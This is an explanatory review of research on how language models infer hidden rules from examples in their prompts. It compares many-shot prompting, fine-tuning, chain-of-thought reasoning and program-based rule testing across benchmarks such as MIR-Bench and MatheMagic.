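An improvement is evidence of induction only if it comes from ruling out a competing rule. "[8, 2, 6] gives 8" is a poor test because it rules out "smallest" but also gives the model the correct answer to copy. "[6, 3, 7] gives 6" is a better test because it also rules out "smallest", but copying the 6 would be wrong. "[3, 7, 9] gives 3" is a useful control because it fits both "first" and "smallest" and copying the 3 would be wrong, so it shouldn't help the model at all.

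### From ten examples to thousands

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) were the first to systematically study prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. According to *AdapShot* (2026), they found substantial improvements and explored two variants of the method that rely less on human-labelled examples.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) looked at where such improvements come from in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. They mostly used models with about seven billion parameters and tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. For a version of Llama 2 adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets. Better formatting can't explain the gain, because they restricted the model to valid labels.

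Much of the improvement seems to have come from having demonstrations more similar to the test question. On the banking questions, picking the most similar demonstration for each test question beat picking one at random by 51.5 points. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage was only 4.9 points, presumably because a random set of that size usually contains something similar. Bertsch and colleagues also prevented demonstrations from attending to others far away in the prompt, while still letting the test question attend to them all. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model was looking up relevant examples rather than building a rule by comparing many of them.

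Format mattered more in tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B that did not restrict the output. At least part of the benefit in these tests came from the models producing fewer invalid labels, and the number of invalid labels kept falling after accuracy had levelled off.

### Inferring functions from up to 2,048 examples

Looking up a similar case works well for sorting customers' questions, but less well for a function that gives different outputs for similar inputs. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 693 functions from introductory programming exercises and gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 demonstrations of each. Only exact outputs counted as correct. They designed the test inputs to be slightly harder than the demonstrations, for example with longer lists or larger numbers. The best model, o1-mini, stayed below 70% accuracy.

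They then selected the 300 functions that seemed most likely to benefit from many examples. The table shows how often four of the models, all now outdated, predicted the right output for these functions, in per cent:

| Model | 16 examples | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
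| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 25.4 |

None of them did better with 1,024 examples than with 64. The context window can't be the main reason, since at most 1% of the prompts with 1,024 examples exceeded it.

To find out whether the models were using the additional information, Yan and colleagues compared these prompts with equally long ones that contained only 16 different examples, some or all repeated. Prompts with new examples generally did better, and their advantage at first grew with length, so most models benefited from the information. Beyond 512 examples the advantage shrank. Repeating all 16 examples equally was generally no better than repeating just one, even though the copies of that one make the other 15 harder to find. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models could find the useful examples but became distracted when they had to combine too many. The experiment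 separates the effect of information from that of length, but it doesn't show whether new examples helped by ruling out candidate rules or by supplying examples closer to the test case.

The models also handled errors surprisingly well when given many examples, which is an advantage over few-shot prompts. With 64 examples, accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight had a wrong output, and it remained respectable even when three quarters did. In the MIRAGE experiments, one wrong example out of three had badly hurt accuracy. When 48 of 64 examples are wrong, the other 16 still follow one rule, and a learner that allows for errors can find it as long as the wrong outputs don't follow a rule of their own.

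### Arithmetic with altered rules

*MatheMagic* changes the rules of arithmetic so that recall from training doesn't help. Its problems are single calculation steps from school exercises, such as 123 + 10, each altered by one of nine rules. These rules include adding a constant to every result, reversing the digits of every number, and writing the result in a different base.

The table gives the results in per cent. In the last two columns, the prompt also stated the rule in words.

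| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 | Rule only | Rule and 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.5 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
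| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 |

Most models score almost 20% with no examples because the altered rule sometimes gives the ordinary answer. For example, one rule swaps two digits in the problem and again in the result. Swapping 1 and 2 turns 123 + 10 into 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping them again gives 133. This is also the ordinary answer, so the example gives no evidence that the rule has changed.

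Most of GPT-5's improvement came with the first 32 examples, though it still gained about four points between 64 and 512. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 19.0% to 34.7% with 64 examples, while a version specialised in mathematics reached only 20.4%, perhaps because its stronger tendencies were harder to override. The two smallest models showed no lasting improvement.

With more examples, Qwen2.5 72B gave the ordinary answer less often but gave more answers that were wrong under both the old rule and the new one. It apparently detected that the rule had changed but did not always infer the new one. It did well at adding a constant or changing the sign of the result, and badly at converting the result to another base.

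### What a plateau means

If a model makes mistakes only because several rules still fit the examples, more examples should solve the problem, provided they are varied enough to tell the rules apart. For a learner that keeps any rule fitting all the examples, the PAC bound on the error rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. GPT-5 was wrong on 26.7% of the altered problems with eight examples. If its error rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been 3.3% with 64 examples and 0.4% with 512. Instead it was 16.7% and 12.8%, so something other than a shortage of examples must have been limiting its accuracy.

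GPT-5 may have failed to find the right rule, or found it and misapplied it. The examples may also have fit more than one rule, which *MatheMagic* acknowledges can happen even with many examples. Giving the model the rule helps to separate these explanations. With the rule and 512 examples, GPT-5 was wrong on only 3.6% of problems, so it could apply most of the rules. Most of its errors without the stated rule were therefore probably failures to identify it.

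MIR-Bench provides similar evidence. When GPT-4o wrote a program for Python to run, as in SolverLearner, accuracy was 53.0% with 16 examples and 55.6% with 1,024. With 1,024 examples, fewer than 2% of attempts failed to produce a program that ran, so most of the wrong answers came from programs that ran but gave the wrong output.

Models may also become worse at using additional evidence as the prompt grows. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) compared transformers with an ideal Bayesian learner in simplified settings. The transformers learned about as efficiently as the ideal learner at first, but much less efficiently in long contexts. Joo and Klabjan argue that this decline is inherent to in-context learning, which would mean that a plateau isn't always due to the difficulty of a particular rule.

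Models that plateau at the same raw accuracy can also fail in different ways. A model could score 89% by applying eight of the nine altered rules perfectly and always failing on the ninth, or by being unreliable on every rule.

Newer models don't all benefit from more examples. *QCalEval* (2026) tests whether models can classify plots used to calibrate quantum computers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 44.4 with no examples to 84.7 with five. All five Qwen3.5 models did best with one example and got worse with more, and the largest declined more steeply. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the best number of examples for the task ranged from none to eight across five models. Two examples greatly improved Llama 3.1 8B but made the larger Llama 3.3 70B much worse.

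### Examples or a written rule?

On the altered arithmetic, every model except GPT-5 did better with a written rule alone than with 512 examples alone. The difference was about 24 points for GPT-4o-mini and 31 for Qwen2.5 72B. So if the rule can be stated, it usually helps to include it in the prompt. De Wynter's results support this, since most of his highest scores came from prompts that combined instructions with up to 100 demonstrations.

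GPT-5 is the exception, scoring 83.7% with the rule alone, 87.2% with the examples alone, and 96.4% with both. One likely reason is that a short description leaves details open. A typical hint was that the digits 2 and 8 had been exchanged. This leaves unclear whether to exchange them before calculating, afterwards or both times, although the prompt often included a note that the change also affected the result. A few examples can settle this, and using them to interpret a given rule requires much less induction than finding one from scratch.

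Stating the rule in the prompt can occasionally make a model less accurate, as it did when Qwen2.5 72B had to rotate digits. Many rotations leave the number unchanged (52 rotated by two places is still 52), so the model could often succeed by giving the ordinary answer. *MatheMagic* suggests that telling a model about a new rule may bias it towards changing the answer, even when the answer should stay the same.

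### Examples in the prompt or in training?

The same examples can be put in a prompt or used for fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two using Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one experiment, the data linked the names of fictional celebrities to descriptions, such as "the director of" an invented film. The data always gave the tested celebrities' names before their descriptions, and the model had to pick the right name for a description. It was almost always right when the data were in the prompt, and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that a model can use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it, but reversing a stated fact is deduction, not induction.

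Their experiment with "derivatoids", made-up transformations that resemble derivatives in calculus, is closer to induction. For example, 35ˣ becomes x³⁵, sin becomes "meep", and products have their own rule. The model saw some combinations of these parts and had to handle new ones. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning with few examples, but more examples hardly changed its score, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The score measured how much of the output overlapped with the right answer, so near misses earned credit and the results can't show which method was more exact.

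Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used a stricter test. They gave 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, strings from an artificial grammar, then checked whether the models assigned new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings made ungrammatical by a single edit. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical string ranks above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 0.5.

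With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. The comparison of in-context learning across all models used at most 32 examples, because some models had short context windows. The best families averaged 0.78 and Llama 3 only 0.59. Comparing these scores with the fine-tuning scores is unfair because fine-tuning had more examples, but it also did better in most models given the same number, and its lead grew as the number increased. When the grammar changed after learning, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the most similar grammar. Fine-tuning therefore seems better at getting close to exact behaviour on one fixed rule, but this didn't help when the rule changed.

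Another use of fine-tuning is to try to teach induction itself. *MatheMagic* describes an attempt with Qwen2.5 7B, using 2,500 prompts of eight examples for each altered rule. The model learned some of the rules but not a general ability to infer them. On new problems with the same rules, accuracy rose by 55.1 points on the sign-changing rule but fell by 21.4 points on the digit-swapping rule. When one rule was left out of the training data, the model improved substantially on it only if it was the sign-changing rule.

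Confavreux and colleagues compared the two methods on a task adapted from Agarwal and colleagues. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and a straight line divided the pairs into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud". Llama3-8B reached similar accuracy with both methods when it had the same examples in the same order. But in context it tended to extend labels along rows and columns containing numbers it had already seen, and to favour the boundary where the two numbers are equal, as if the task were to pick the larger number. These preferences, which came from the model's prior, weakened with more examples, but traces remained even with 200 examples of each class.

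### Order and wording

In one version of this task, the examples strictly alternated between the two classes. The model continued the alternation and ignored the numbers, so it gave every new pair the same label, even pairs that appeared in the prompt with the other label. Alternation fits every example as well as the intended boundary does, so adding more alternating examples can't show which rule is intended. More complicated patterns, such as one that repeats every eight labels, had little or no effect.

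The order of the examples can matter even when it contains no pattern. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that reordering the same few examples could change a model's performance from near the best known results to the level of random guessing. An order that worked well for one model didn't necessarily work well for another.

Recent tests find smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on tasks such as classifying news and solving maths problems. When the order changed, accuracy varied by an average standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the examples changed. Larger models were generally more stable, though GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than most, at 2.3 points. The study did not include the full GPT-5 or any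 Claude model.

For classification, Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling the examples changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with ten. But grouping the examples by label lowered a Llama 2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points, even with 1,169 examples of 151 types of request.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions to problems in mathematics and detective stories, and found that the order of the examples mattered more as their number grew. Examples whose questions were most similar to the new one also gave worse results than the least similar, the opposite of what they found for banking questions. They explain that two problems can look alike but require different methods, so the solution to a similar problem may mislead. Copying from the nearest case therefore explains success on these tasks poorly, but the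 tasks test known methods of reasoning more than the discovery of a hidden rule.

Sensitivity to wording depends strongly on the model. On *MatheMagic*, the standard deviation of accuracy across four versions of the instructions was at most 1.4 points for GPT-5, but 9 to 14 points for Llama3 8B. Two versions asked for intermediate steps and two only for the answer, so wording wasn't the only difference. When Ghosh and colleagues changed the symbols but kept the grammar the same, in-context learning did worst on strings that used tokens the model had rarely seen in pre-training. Fine-tuning was much less affected.

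## Does chain-of-thought help a model find the rule?

Chain-of-thought helps models apply rules that take many steps, but the evidence that it helps them find rules is much weaker. In several experiments from 2024 and 2025, models did worse on tasks with a hidden rule when they reasoned in writing than when they answered directly. Most of those models are now old, and later work suggests that the right training can reverse the effect.

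### Why written steps should help

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens of the prompt at once. When the model answers directly, this limits how many operations it can do one after another, however long the prompt is. With chain-of-thought, the tokens the model writes become part of its input, so it can write down an intermediate result and then go through all its layers again to work out the next one.

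Suppose a prompt describes a long series of shuffles of five cups, and the model has to give their final order. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on a problem of this kind and on others that seem to require many operations in sequence. Transformers that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers to solve these problems, while those that didn't needed a very large number of layers or could not solve them at all. A single layer could compute parity without written steps, because a network can combine the digits in parallel.

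Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer of fixed depth that first writes about T steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the benefit depends on the number of steps. If the number of steps grows like log n, where n is the number of input tokens, it adds very little. If it grows like n, the transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed amount of memory, the type of machine that can solve six of de Wynter's nine tasks. If it can grow like any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

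These results are about applying a known procedure. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs typically make the transformer simulate a machine, with the written tokens recording the machine's state. The weights already contain the machine's rules. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them.

Chain-of-thought might still help with induction, because searching for a rule also takes a series of steps. With the rules in the Evo2 study, for example, a model that writes out its reasoning could try one pair of operations, check it against the demonstrations, reject it and try another. A model that answers directly has to fit any search into a single pass. But a written search works only if the model generates the right candidate rule and checks it correctly, and no theorem guarantees that it will do both.

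### Demonstrations with and without reasoning

Chain-of-thought became popular in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues used demonstrations with worked reasoning. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this method with much better results than direct answering. Li and colleagues point out that just telling a model to think step by step also helps, and that demonstrations with incorrect reasoning can help too. Writing intermediate steps therefore seems to matter at least as much as the content of the demonstrated steps.

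The choice between these methods matters a great deal for induction. With the bare demonstration "[6, 3, 7] gives 6", the model has to find the rule itself. A demonstration that adds reasoning, such as "The first item of [6, 3, 7] is 6, so the answer is 6", states the rule, so a model that then does well may only be applying it. To test whether chain-of-thought helps a model find a rule, an experimenter should provide bare pairs and then ask the model to reason.

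Many of chain-of-thought's successes are on tasks with no hidden rule to find. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, lists arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logical deduction among the tasks where it often helps. In most of these, the model already knows the rules and has to apply them.

### Direct answering on nine benchmarks

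*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answering with chain-of-thought on 16 models and nine datasets, including ARC puzzles, List Functions and MiniSCAN. Both methods used the same demonstrations, which were input-output pairs without worked reasoning. Direct answering scored 5.10 percentage points higher on average, a relative gain of 20.42%, which implies averages of about 30% for direct answering and 25% for chain-of-thought.

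More elaborate reasoning methods did even worse. The same calculation gives an average of about 22% for ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and 20% for tree-of-thought, which explores several lines of reasoning. Direct answering had a much larger advantage on grids and other symbolic puzzles (42% in relative terms) than on text (10%). This advantage sometimes disappeared for the largest models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

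One possible cause is that reasoning puts several hundred tokens between the demonstrations and the answer, which may make it harder for the model to continue the pattern. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models write irrelevant text before answering. The models recited between one and eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer.

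In another experiment, the team moved the model's written reasoning before the demonstrations in the prompt and asked for a direct answer. Accuracy was substantially higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought, so the distance between the demonstrations and the answer was part of the problem. But the models still did worse than with no reasoning at all. On two datasets, they did better after writing irrelevant text than after reasoning about the task, even when the irrelevant text was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have misled them.

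Zheng and colleagues then tested finding and applying the rule separately, on List Functions and MiniSCAN. The models were worse at stating the rule than at applying the correct rule when they had it. Cheng and colleagues had concluded the opposite, but in their arithmetic task the model only had to choose a base. Qiu and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 could write good rules for MiniSCAN but not follow them. In their study, however, a program had helped GPT-4 by testing its candidate rules.

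On MiniSCAN, the models both stated the rule and applied it correctly in separate tests in only 5.32% of cases, but 16.65% of their answers with chain-of-thought were right. At least two thirds of the right answers therefore came in cases where the model had failed one or both tests. On List Functions, the two figures were close.

The team's explanation is that two processes contribute to an answer. In explicit inference, the model writes down a rule and follows it. In implicit inference, it picks up the pattern without stating it, as it does when answering directly. On this account, chain-of-thought does badly because the explicit rule is often wrong and the added text weakens the implicit process. The explanation also fits the MIRAGE experiments, in which GPT-4o gave fewer correct answers when it had to write a rule first.

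Zheng and colleagues compared the two processes on items that models got right with chain-of-thought. Cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering also succeeded were more common than cases where the rule was right but direct answering failed, by a factor of 7.5 on List Functions and 3.6 on MiniSCAN. This suggests that the process behind direct answering also produced some of the chain-of-thought answers, but success with both methods doesn't prove it. Some of the MiniSCAN gap may also arise because each set of rules covers several invented words, so a model that has misunderstood one of them can still translate commands that don't contain it.

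The main comparison left out reasoning models, which can't answer directly. In a smaller test on three datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, the most closely related non-reasoning model, averaged 26.5% with direct answers. R1 did better on the two sets of visual puzzles and worse on translation into an artificial language. The other two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, averaged 18.7% and 13.5%, but they are smaller than the models that answered directly. The comparison with V3 suggests that long reasoning made little difference overall, though it used far more tokens.

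### Can a model reach the answer without the steps?

If implicit inference is real, a model's activations might contain enough to produce the right answer before the model writes any reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested this on 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

1. They took the model's activations at points in its written reasoning and inserted them into the direct prompt. Some of these produced the correct answer and others didn't.
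2. For each question, they used both groups to calculate a direction, roughly from the unsuccessful activations towards the successful ones.
3. They turned the direct prompt's last activation vector towards that direction once, then let the model write a short answer.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% with direct answers, 69% with chain-of-thought and 85% with the adjustment. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52%, 77% and 86%. The adjusted models used about a tenth as many tokens as chain-of-thought.

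Building the direction requires knowing which activations lead to the correct answer, so this method is not practical for answering new questions. The direction may also carry information about the answer itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small change to the activations can replace many written steps, but weaker evidence that the model had already inferred the rule.

### Hidden rules in games

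The tests above usually scored a model's answer for a new input. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scored the stated rule instead. Models read records of chess, poker, dice or blackjack games and had to work out the rules, some ordinary and some invented. For example, an invented rule might let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally, or let a roll of the dice beat all others if its total was a prime number.

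Each chess game had eight kinds of piece, four with ordinary rules and four with special ones. Each set of four rules came from a list of six, which allows 15 choices per set, so using every combination gave 15 × 15 = 225 games. Each piece appeared at least three times, but three moves may not be enough to identify a rule.

Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right. On one special chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Similar gaps appeared on special rules in the other games.

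The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the reasoning group included Grok-3-Mini, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, while the other group was made up of large flagship models. Size could therefore explain part of the gap, though probably not for OpenAI's o3, which was also in the reasoning group. Second, GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the true one, by majority vote over three attempts. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it may have been more likely to accept rules worded like its own.

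A later part of the study avoids the problem of comparing different models. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template for listing the relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them, added worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and limited the output to 1,000 tokens. Together, these changes raised accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and the reasoning models overtook the non-reasoning models in most games. This shows that the earlier low scores came largely from how the models used their reasoning, which a prompt could change. The study doesn't show that reasoning is better, because the non-reasoning models didn't get the same help.

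### When each step makes the error larger

Jin and colleagues also constructed a mathematical model of reasoning. Let y be the correct answer and mₖ the model's belief after k steps, both written as vectors. At each step the model asks itself a sub-question and gets some evidence, gₖ, which moves its belief:

gₖ = αₖ(y − mₖ₋₁) + εₖ

mₖ = mₖ₋₁ + γₖgₖ

The number αₖ lies between −1 and 1 and measures how well the sub-question targets what is still wrong with the belief. It is negative if the question is misleading. The term εₖ is random noise from mistakes in answering the sub-question, and γₖ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model reacts to the evidence. If eₖ = mₖ − y is the remaining error, then

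eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

(Substituting the first two equations actually gives a plus sign before the noise, but this makes no difference because the noise is symmetric.)

Without noise, an error that starts at 1 falls to 0.17 after five steps if γα is 0.3 at every step, because each step multiplies it by 0.7. If γα is −0.3, each step multiplies the error by 1.3, and it grows to 3.7 over the same five steps. Whether the error shrinks or grows depends on whether the questions the model generates are useful.

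The paper then states that the expected squared error falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, with a single best length. This doesn't follow if the step size, the noise level and the typical quality of the questions stay the same. In that case, each change in the expected squared error is a fixed positive multiple of the one before, so an error that starts to fall keeps falling until it levels off. For it to rise again, later steps have to be worse than earlier ones, for example because the model drifts onto irrelevant questions.

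That may happen in practice. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several studies in which accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, peaked and then declined. But when Jin and colleagues classified the errors of three reasoning models in the games, stopping their reasoning too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of errors in every game. The most common error, at 40% to 61%, was doing arithmetic on things that aren't quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. The models also generalised from too few moves and invented rules that nothing in the record supported.

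Two studies of simpler networks suggest that training determines whether reasoning steps help. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), a network repeatedly revises its estimate of a linear function's coefficients. The variety of pre-training tasks determines whether the revisions remain stable and how many are best. The number of examples in the prompt determines how fast the error falls and how low it can get. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) describes a similar network trained on the steps of gradient descent. With enough training steps and long enough contexts, it can recover gradient descent exactly. Otherwise, its error may stay bounded or keep growing as it reasons for longer.

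### Grammars and exceptions

Psychologists have found that people sometimes learn a pattern better when they don't try to put it into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this finding to look for tasks where chain-of-thought might hurt a model's performance. Two of their tasks involve learning from examples.

In the first task, a model saw 15 strings generated by an artificial grammar and had to decide whether a new string came from the same grammar. The wrong strings differed from correct ones by a single letter. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% with chain-of-thought. Guessing would give 50%. On a smaller set of the same problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. Most other models lost between 2 and 9 percentage points with chain-of-thought, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet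 showed no significant change.

GPT-4o may not have worked out the grammar when it answered directly. Changing one letter often creates a pair of letters that never occurs in the examples, so a model could do well just by noticing unusual pairs. The transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on invented languages seemed to rely on such statistics. Chain-of-thought may have made GPT-4o abandon a good statistical method for a poor explicit rule.

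The other task was to learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label correctly for eight of them, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. The model went through the list repeatedly, with feedback after each answer, until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 passes with direct answers and 12.5 with chain-of-thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.3 and 6.4.

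With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight correct labels out of ten, the number the general rule covers. The correct labels for the two exceptions were in the prompt after the first round of feedback, so the model only had to look them up. When Liu and colleagues told models to match licence plates, chain-of-thought did as well as direct answering.

The vehicle result is evidence that chain-of-thought can make behaviour less exact, but not that it prevents induction. GPT-4o seems to have found a general rule and relied on it too much, on a task where memorising works better than any rule. An experimenter who scored only the final labels would have missed this. Relying on a general rule could help on a task whose rule has no exceptions.

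Liu and colleagues chose their tasks because verbal thinking hurts people on them, so the size of these losses is weak evidence of how often chain-of-thought hurts in general. Chain-of-thought had no consistent harmful effect on three of their six tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 53% to 94% on one set of sentences when the model had to judge whether two statements contradicted each other, which is a deductive task that uses familiar rules of logic.

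### Training a model to state the rule

The results so far mostly come from models that were asked to reason but not trained to find rules. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* presents ERIM, a method that adds this training. Its tasks use images, and the questions make no sense without the demonstrations. For instance, nonsense words may stand for visual features, or the answer may come from an unstated arithmetic operation on numbers in the picture.

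ERIM starts from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can process images, and trains it in two stages. First, the model learns from examples that include written reasoning. A larger language model wrote this reasoning from descriptions of the images, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that gave both the right rule and the right answer. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depends only on the final answer and its format.

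The table compares ways of using the same small model by their percentage correct on two benchmarks. The averages for direct answers are calculated from the paper's scores for individual tasks.

| Method | VL-ICL | TrueMICL |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no extra training | 59.9 | 32.8 |
| Prompt asks for reasoning | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Prompt asks for the rule, then the answer | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| ERIM training | 78.5 | 61.9 |

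Without training, asking for reasoning made the model perform worse, as in "The Curse of CoT". Asking specifically for the rule worked better, but on VL-ICL it still did much worse than direct answering. After training, the model did much better than it ever had with direct answers.

The full training method raised the average across all tasks from 49.7% to 72.3%. Fine-tuning on the same data with direct answers raised it to 60.1%, so almost half of the gain didn't require a written rule. Reinforcement learning with reasoning, but without the examples of correct rules, reached 68.2%, so those examples added only about four points on average. On a task with pictures of clocks, the model did slightly better without them. The ablation doesn't include reinforcement learning with direct answers, so some of the remaining gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than reasoning.

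Reasoning models also made good use of more examples on the clock task. OpenVLThinker-3B, a small model trained for visual reasoning, rose from 44% with two demonstrations to 74% with six, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answering directly, rose from 32% to 49%. But on a task about scenes of simple objects, OpenVLThinker averaged 16.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, again answering directly, averaged 22.6%. Text-only tasks provide stronger evidence for reasoning models. GPT-5 kept improving on the altered arithmetic of *MatheMagic* as it got more examples, and o3-mini found far more of the string rules in InductionBench than GPT-4o did. But these results compare different models, so they have the same weakness as the results from the games.

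*Watch and Learn* (2026) tests the effect of stating the rule in the training prompts. A model that had to infer the rule from demonstrations gained 17 to 22 points over the untrained model. When the prompts also stated the rule, the gain was only about 12 points, and the model relied less on the demonstrations. This is consistent with the ERIM results, because ERIM's prompts leave the model to work out the rule. Both studies suggest that a model learns induction much better by inferring rules than by being given them.

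### More or less reasoning in the same model

Many recent models have a reasoning-effort setting, so researchers can vary the amount of reasoning without changing the model. *CaveBench* (2026) comes closest to testing induction in this way, although it tests abduction (inferring a hidden explanation from observations) with six-step questions about physical devices. Raising the effort from low to high increased the share of questions that OpenAI's Sol answered entirely correctly from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered it from 15.5% to 8.0% for a Gemini model.

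The effect also varied within one model. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on questions about driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on questions about stress in transparent materials. There were only ten questions on each device, so the drop amounts to two questions. *CaveBench* suggests that with more reasoning, a model may use more details of an image without interpreting them correctly, and that these misreadings then affect later steps. This resembles the error model above, in which more steps help only if the evidence at each step is good.

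Results for rule application are more consistent, at least on long problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on deductions about which objects are in front of or behind others. On the longest chains, accuracy rose from 64.5% at low effort to 94.0% at high effort, but only from 53.0% to 65.0% on logically equivalent rewordings of the same problems. *Argo-Bench* (2026) likewise found that every increase in effort helped the GPT-6 and Claude models on tasks using company data.

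Chain-of-thought may not help with short, exact tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, comparing the same model with thinking on and off. With one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off. Thinking made practically no difference to Gemma4-31B on four tasks that it already did almost perfectly.

Effort and thinking settings are imperfect controls on how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that, for most combinations of model and task, the effort setting changed the length of the reasoning only slightly, and on arithmetic hardly at all. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that when thinking is switched off, models often write out their reasoning in the visible answer instead, especially when the question is open-ended. A small difference in results between two settings may therefore mean that the model reasoned about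 the same amount in both.

Researchers can also vary the amount of computation without any written reasoning. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network that learns from examples in its input and does its intermediate reasoning in its activations. The network solved 21% of tasks within two attempts at low effort, 27% at medium and 29.5% at high. Extra computation helped it learn from examples without having to put a rule into words, which supports the view that the harm in the earlier experiments came from poor written rules and not from the additional steps.

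## Does it help to test a proposed rule before using it?

Testing helps a great deal when a computer can run the proposed rules, but only if the model has proposed the right one. By the end of 2026, AI systems could solve almost all of the best-known rule-finding puzzles, often by proposing rules and checking them. But some of the same models failed nearly every time on a new set of puzzles whose rules they had to find in drawings.

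### Writing rules as programs

As in the refinement loop of Qiu and colleagues, the model proposes several candidate rules and a computer tests them on the demonstrations. The model first translates each rule into a short program. The computer discards any program that gives a wrong output and runs one that passes on the new input. The table shows this for the three lists used earlier, with [8, 2, 5] as the new input.

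| Program | [2, 5, 9] gives 2 | [1, 8, 4] gives 1 | [6, 3, 7] gives 6 | Result | [8, 2, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 2 | 1 | 6 | kept | 8 |
| Smallest item | 2 | 1 | 3 | discarded | – |
| First if below 7, otherwise last | 2 | 1 | 6 | kept | 5 |

Two programs pass the test but give different outputs for the new list, so the system still needs a way to choose, such as taking the shortest program or the one the model wrote most often. This choice again depends on a prior, and in practice much of that prior comes from which rules the model tends to write.

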